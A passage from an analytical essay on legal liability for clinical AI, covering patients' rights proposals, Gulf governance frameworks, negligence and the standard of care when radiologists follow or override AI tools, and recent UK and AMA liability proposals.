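Many countries, including Qatar, Britain and the United States, have a charter of patients' rights. Solaiman proposes adding an AI bill of rights to these charters. Patients would have rights to informed consent, to an explanation of why AI was used and to information about how it uses their data. They could opt out of AI where an appropriate human alternative exists. They would also have a simple way to seek redress, such as complaining to a hospital AI committee, which could resolve the matter or refer it through ethics or legal channels.

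Abu Dhabi has adopted part of this. Its Department of Health (DoH) requires that patients be told when AI contributes to a clinical decision and gives them a right to opt out "where applicable". The value of an opt-out depends on the alternative. If a hospital has cut its radiology staff because it relies on AI, a patient who refuses the tool may face a long wait or have to go elsewhere.

The complaints route has a more serious weakness. The committee would belong to the hospital, which may itself be liable, and Solaiman does not say that it could award compensation. He also reports that most hospitals do not yet have such a committee. A committee could still be useful if it had to give patients the relevant records and tell them where to bring a claim.

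For appeals, Solaiman draws on a proposal by I. Glenn Cohen and others. A patient could ask for a review of an important AI decision, such as a diagnosis that she or her doctor doubts or a decision to treat someone else first. Human experts would consider the details of her case and could correct any AI mistakes. Dubai's policy already requires AI systems to have a built-in process for users to challenge significant decisions, although a "user" could be the doctor rather than the patient.

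An appeal is most useful to patients who know a decision has gone against them and still have time to change it, such as someone a triage system has sent to the back of the queue. The woman with the missed tumour was told her scan was clear, so she had no reason to appeal, and by the time she learned of the mistake she needed compensation.

### Soft law from a critic of soft law

These guidelines are in some tension with Solaiman's other work. He faults the WHO for technical guidance that offers patients no redress, yet he led the writing of a technical checklist that nobody has to follow. He answered this in *Developing a Legal Framework for AI in Qatar and Beyond*, while the guidelines were still being developed. He describes them there as soft law "in the interim" to fill some of the legal gaps, and says that Qatar must then consider how to develop a comprehensive legal framework.

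This fits his four-stage account, in which guidelines are a stopgap until legislation arrives. Advising researchers who are building systems now is also reasonable, since a statute may be years away. And the TLA leaves redress mainly to the clinical phase, so it may be unfair to expect a research checklist to provide much of it.

But he gives no date for the end of the interim. The grant ended in June 2024, and in December 2025 he still described certification as something the ministry could introduce. Ghaly and Gerke spoke at a symposium that closed with a panel on developing liability rules for Qatar, according to Al Bawaba's *WCM-Q symposium explores law and ethics of AI harms in healthcare*. Until Qatar adopts such rules, the guidelines are open to much the same objection that Solaiman makes to the WHO's guidelines.

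### Costs, experts and centralized states

Solaiman acknowledges that the TLA has limits. The research phase could duplicate the work of the ethics boards that already review medical studies. Few people, even in the wealthy Gulf states, know enough about AI, ethics, law and health care to sit on the new committees. In poorer countries, extra governance could worsen inequities. In the EU, it would add to the cost and complexity of the AI Act. He also concedes that the TLA may be unnecessary red tape, since other lifecycle frameworks exist. In response, he proposes building its requirements into existing reviews and audits, and scaling them back where a country already does the same work.

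The *npj* paper acknowledges that the Gulf approach works partly because Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have compact health systems and strong central governments, as BMJ Future Health reports. Qatar's health ministry can advise on the guidelines, approve a committee and control access to national data. In the United States, several bodies would have to cooperate, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

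Another limit is that each phase comes from a different country, so a patient in Doha would not benefit from Dubai's requirement to report incidents. Solaiman argues that the phases reinforce one another, so that records from a Qatari-style checklist would help a manufacturer get approval in a Saudi-style system and later help a Dubai-style regulator investigate an injury. This is plausible, but he gives no example of an AI system that has gone through all three phases.

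In an outside review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) rated 19 governance frameworks, including the TLA (*From Bench to Bedside*). They used an adapted tool for judging guidance on health systems. The TLA scored 50 percent overall, which counted as moderate quality. It scored 7 out of 7 for explaining the problem, 3 for how feasible it would be to implement and 1 for the methods used to develop it, the lowest methods score of any framework.

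The low score for methods is partly due to genre, because the tool gives higher scores for reviewing evidence systematically and explaining how recommendations were agreed, and law articles rarely do either. The score for implementation is more worrying for a proposal meant to be practical, although 17 of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or less. Alami and colleagues concluded that no framework was comprehensive and combined them into their own model. They list liability among the matters that governance frameworks should address, but none of the six processes and four mechanisms in their model deals specifically with compensating injured patients.

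## 2026: when AI sets the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that her doctor did worse than a competent doctor would have done. Solaiman's latest argument is about what happens to that comparison when the AI is better than most competent doctors, or when the doctor's employer requires her to use it.

In 2024, Solaiman and Malik wrote that following AI advice might become part of the standard of care, and they feared that companies would then decide through their products what counts as proper treatment. In December 2025, Solaiman wrote that if AI outperformed clinicians across much of medicine, judges would have to decide whether to align the standard of care with its outputs. In April 2026, he told BMJ Future Health that "we need to change how laws work" if an employer requires a doctor to use AI or "the AI itself sets the standard of care". He said tort law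 "doesn't deal with this yet", but did not specify the change he wanted.

These problems are separate. A hospital could require a mediocre tool that no court would regard as the standard of care, and a court could find a doctor careless for ignoring a tool that no hospital required.

"Sets the standard" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a competent doctor would consult the tool, which is a fairly ordinary development, since courts already expect doctors to use X-rays. Or it could mean that a competent doctor would do whatever the tool recommends. Solaiman's worry is much more serious in the second case, because a company could then change doctors' legal duties by updating its software, and a doctor who followed a wrong answer would by definition have given proper care.

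### Following and overriding

A radiologist can follow or override the mammogram tool, and the tool can be right or wrong. If the radiologist follows a correct answer or overrides a wrong one, the patient gets the right diagnosis and has no claim, because negligence requires harm.

In the third combination, the tool marks the scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and both miss a tumour. Discussing a similar case involving a brain tumour, Berz argues that a doctor who relied on the tool has probably acted reasonably if a body such as NICE had recommended it. The doctor is more exposed to liability if they used the tool outside its intended scope or on a type of patient for whom nobody had validated it. If the woman had reported a lump, the radiologist could not safely rely on the tool alone. Berz adds that the doctor may have a duty to investigate further when the stakes are grave and the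 system gives no discernible reason for its answer.

In the fourth, the tool flags a tumour, the radiologist dismisses the flag, and the woman has cancer. Dismissing the flag may not have been negligent, even though it looks damning in hindsight. Berz gives figures for a routine mammogram to show how easily doctors overestimate what a positive result means. About 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 90 percent of those cancers but also flags 9 percent of the healthy women. Among 10,000 women, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 891, so only about 9 percent of the flagged women have cancer.

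A radiologist who dismissed every flag would therefore be right in about ten of every eleven cases. She would still be careless, because further imaging is a small burden compared with a missed cancer. A court would ask whether she had a good reason to dismiss the particular flag in dispute, such as earlier scans showing that the same harmless mark had not changed for years.

Both of the harmful cases depend heavily on records. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to note what they asked, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Berz argues that English courts may draw an inference against a defendant who should have kept a record and did not. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the High Court declined to draw one from a missing call log that nobody had a duty to keep. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, hospitals in the EU will have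 to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. A woman who learns of her tumour after a year may find that the hospital has deleted the log, and have to rely on other record-keeping duties.

### When the hospital makes the tool compulsory

If the hospital only requires radiologists to look at the tool's answer, their position changes little, because they still make the decision. It changes much more if they have to follow the answer, or if the hospital gives them so many scans that they have no time to check it.

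Suppose the radiologist follows a wrong answer under such a policy. Her employer's instructions are not a complete defence, since she should not send a patient home if she can see that the tool is wrong. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, quoted by Clyde & Co, regards reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and a doctor with no time or authority to disagree is in a different situation from one who could have checked. The patient's case against the hospital becomes stronger because the hospital chose the tool and removed a safeguard. An NHS trust that had to pay the patient could try to recover the money from the developer under their contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

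This still leaves a gap, because the trust's non-delegable duty is only to ensure that somebody takes reasonable care. If the developer, the trust and the radiologist were all careful and the tool was still wrong, the trust probably hasn't breached that duty. Duffourc and Gerke's cancer patient faced the same gap. Compulsory use widens it, since a radiologist without discretion has fewer opportunities to be careless.

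If the radiologist overrides the tool and the tool was right, she has broken a hospital rule as well as missed a cancer. The patient's lawyers would cite that rule much as they would cite a guideline. It should carry less weight than a guideline, though, because NICE assesses whether a tool is clinically effective, while a hospital may have bought it mainly to save time. Berz considers it riskier to rely on tools that mainly speed up work than on tools that improve diagnosis. If the override was negligent, the hospital would normally be vicariously liable even though the radiologist disobeyed its rule, because she was still doing her job.

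English law can therefore assign liability when AI use is compulsory, and it places much of that liability on the hospital. Solaiman's claim is stronger for the United States, because many hospital doctors there are independent contractors.

### Warnings that doctors cannot use

American law also has the learned intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. Solaiman, following Price, doubts that the rule suits tools that doctors cannot understand.

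A radiologist doesn't need to know how an AI tool works to act on a warning that it misses more tumours in dense breast tissue. She could order an ultrasound for those patients. But the rule fits badly when the risk lies in an individual answer, because the manufacturer cannot warn her that the tool has misread a particular scan, and she may have no way to tell.

Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing everything about how they work. Berz replies that a doctor who does not know the details of a drug trial can still rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, but that the current validation of AI gives no such assurance. If she is right, better trials would make the learned intermediary rule more defensible even if AI systems remained black boxes.

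Compulsory use is a bigger problem for the rule than opacity is. A warning helps the patient only if the person who receives it can act on it. If the hospital orders its radiologists to follow the tool, the manufacturer should have to warn the hospital, and a court should not treat a warning to the radiologist as enough.

Developers can also seek protection in their contracts. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That reasoning makes some sense if doctors do make the decisions. But a hospital could sign the same agreement and then order its doctors to follow the tool, leaving the doctors responsible for decisions they were not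 free to make. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. He was speaking about AI generally, so his remark does not show that the Alabama approach is outdated in medicine.

### Better than the average doctor

Michael Froomkin and his co-authors predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors to use machines for some diagnoses once the machines were demonstrably better. Berz quotes this prediction and disagrees, arguing that doctors do not breach their duty merely by declining to defer to a system that is more accurate on average. She developed this position independently of Solaiman's argument about the standard of care, which she does not discuss.

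Her first reason is reliability. She cites research in which machine-learning models of a kind used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. These findings apply to the models tested, and this part of her argument will weaken as systems improve. She also cites strong results, including a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems beat 85 percent of doctors, and groups combining humans and AI did even better.

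Her second reason would still hold if AI became much more accurate. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. It may also improve results overall while doing worse for people with rare conditions or for minorities who are missing from its training data. The point about patients is convincing, but the point about doctors is weaker because English law judges a doctor against an ordinarily skilled member of the profession. An exceptional radiologist might justify trusting her own judgment over the tool's answer, but a below-average one has more reason than most to defer to it.

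Berz would accept a duty to use AI under three conditions. The tool needs regulatory approval, endorsement from a body such as NICE or a medical royal college, and enough published information about its data and limits for doctors to judge when to use it. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to give a reason beyond unease, such as that the tool was unavailable, that the patient had refused it or that the case was one the tool wasn't designed for.

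Berz adds that doctors would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. A screen might show that the estimate was based mainly on a lesion's size and growth, how uncertain the estimate was, and whether the patient differed from those in the training data.

This last requirement may be too strict. Suppose a tool cannot explain its answers but reliably finds tumours in women like this patient. If the radiologist ignores it without a clinical reason, the lack of an explanation seems a poor defence. Berz acknowledges that such explanations can overwhelm doctors or give them misplaced confidence. Evidence that the tool works for similar patients would be a better basis for the duty, and a doctor can have it without knowing how the tool reached its answer.

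Solaiman and Malik fear that companies will set the standard. Berz answers this well by giving that role to public and professional bodies. She also notes that "standard of care" can mean either the benchmark of the reasonable doctor, which stays the same, or the actions a reasonable doctor would take, which change over time. On this view, AI can change what doctors must do without replacing the human benchmark.

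NICE endorsements would be hard to keep current because a developer might replace the endorsed version of a tool within a few months. Solaiman pointed out in 2025 that systems that keep learning can also drift without any deliberate change by the manufacturer. An endorsement would therefore have to specify which versions it covers and require new tests after significant changes.

Berz also accepts that negligence law has limits. She suggests that proportionate liability or a targeted no-fault scheme may work better than stretching the existing rules when opacity makes it impractical to establish who caused the harm. She also suggests that broad changes to the rules on causation would probably need legislation. On that point she is close to Solaiman.

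### Negligent for not using AI

The Taskforce's July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, is the most direct challenge to Solaiman's claim that tort law does not deal with AI as the standard of care. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it to cover harm that nobody caused deliberately. They wrote that a professional could be liable for failing to use AI "when a professional exercising reasonable care and skill would have done so" (quoted in the Law Gazette).

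Their example for medicine, as Clyde & Co report, is a radiologist who does not use a system effective at identifying tumours. The radiologist could still rely on *Bolam* if a responsible body of colleagues also worked without the system. But under *Bolitho* those colleagues' reasons would have to withstand logical analysis, which would become harder as the evidence for the system improved.

The Taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee a system's outputs "likely to be found negligent", according to Legal Futures, a legal news site. It did not conclude that doctors must do what the AI recommends. So the radiologist may have to use the tool and also check it. Clyde & Co admit that this is hard to reconcile with a tool that is more accurate than its user. If she overrides it on instinct, she may add more mistakes than she prevents. Her oversight is most useful when she has information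 the tool lacks, such as the patient's symptoms or a fault in the image.

This deals with the milder reading of Solaiman's claim, that a competent doctor would consult the tool. Expert witnesses would tell the court what competent radiologists do, and the court would change its expectations as practice changed. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, also concludes that the standard of care will evolve as tools become more capable and more widely used. He belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting of the statement, so he is not an independent judge of it.

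But this flexibility could bring about what Solaiman and Malik feared. Under *Bolam*, the standard of care depends largely on what doctors do, which depends partly on what their hospitals buy. If most hospitals bought the same mammogram tool, using it would become normal practice, and a radiologist who worked without it would need a good explanation. The tool's maker would have helped set the standard without a judge deciding that it should. *Bolitho* offers some protection because a court can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, but the patient would need an expert willing to criticize what most hospitals do.

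Solaiman also asked how a patient could prove causation when responsibility is spread between doctors and AI. The Taskforce expects the usual test to work in most cases. Under that test, the patient must show that she would not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's carelessness. Where that is too demanding, a court might ask whether the carelessness materially contributed to the harm.

The Taskforce is less reassuring about claims against developers. It thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm caused by carelessness, but in most circumstances it does not expect the developer of a general-purpose model to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A patient might therefore have a claim against the developer of a mammogram tool but not against the developer of a chatbot that her doctor consulted about the same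 scan. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review whether strict liability should extend to pure software. In the EU, the revised PLD will cover software, but only products that reach the market or enter service after it starts to apply in December 2026.

### Doctors ask for protection

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization in the United States, does want new legislation. It appears to have reached this view independently of Solaiman, though both are concerned with compulsory AI. On 29 October 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses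 when a patient sues.

Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.

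The AMA's argument is good when the doctor could not have caught the error. Its example is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify what information the system used. Other experts point to triage systems that misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor's knowledge. Because that doctor never saw a recommendation, she could neither follow nor override it, and holding her liable for it would be unfair.

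In many other cases, the proposed protection would add little or go too far. A doctor who used the tool with reasonable care already has a defence to negligence. The protection would matter most to a doctor who followed the manufacturer's instructions but was careless in some other way, such as the radiologist who accepted a clear result and ignored the woman's report of a lump. Protecting that radiologist for using the tool "as intended" would deny the patient a valid claim. The protection should apply only if the doctor also acted reasonably on everything else she knew.

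The patient also needs somebody else to sue. Insurance pays only if the developer is liable, and American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to health-care software. If a state protected doctors before it set rules for developers, the woman with the missed tumour could lose her claim against the radiologist and gain nothing in return. Qatar would run the same risk if it introduced Solaiman's certification defence before a no-fault scheme.

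The rules for developers will face opposition. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. But AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Liability for whoever requires a tool is the most promising part of the AMA's plan. Patients could sue the party that chose the tool and could have tested it first, which would fill much of the gap Solaiman sees when an employer requires AI. But a legislature would have to define "require" carefully, because a hospital could call a tool optional and still expect its radiologists to read more scans a day than anyone could without it.
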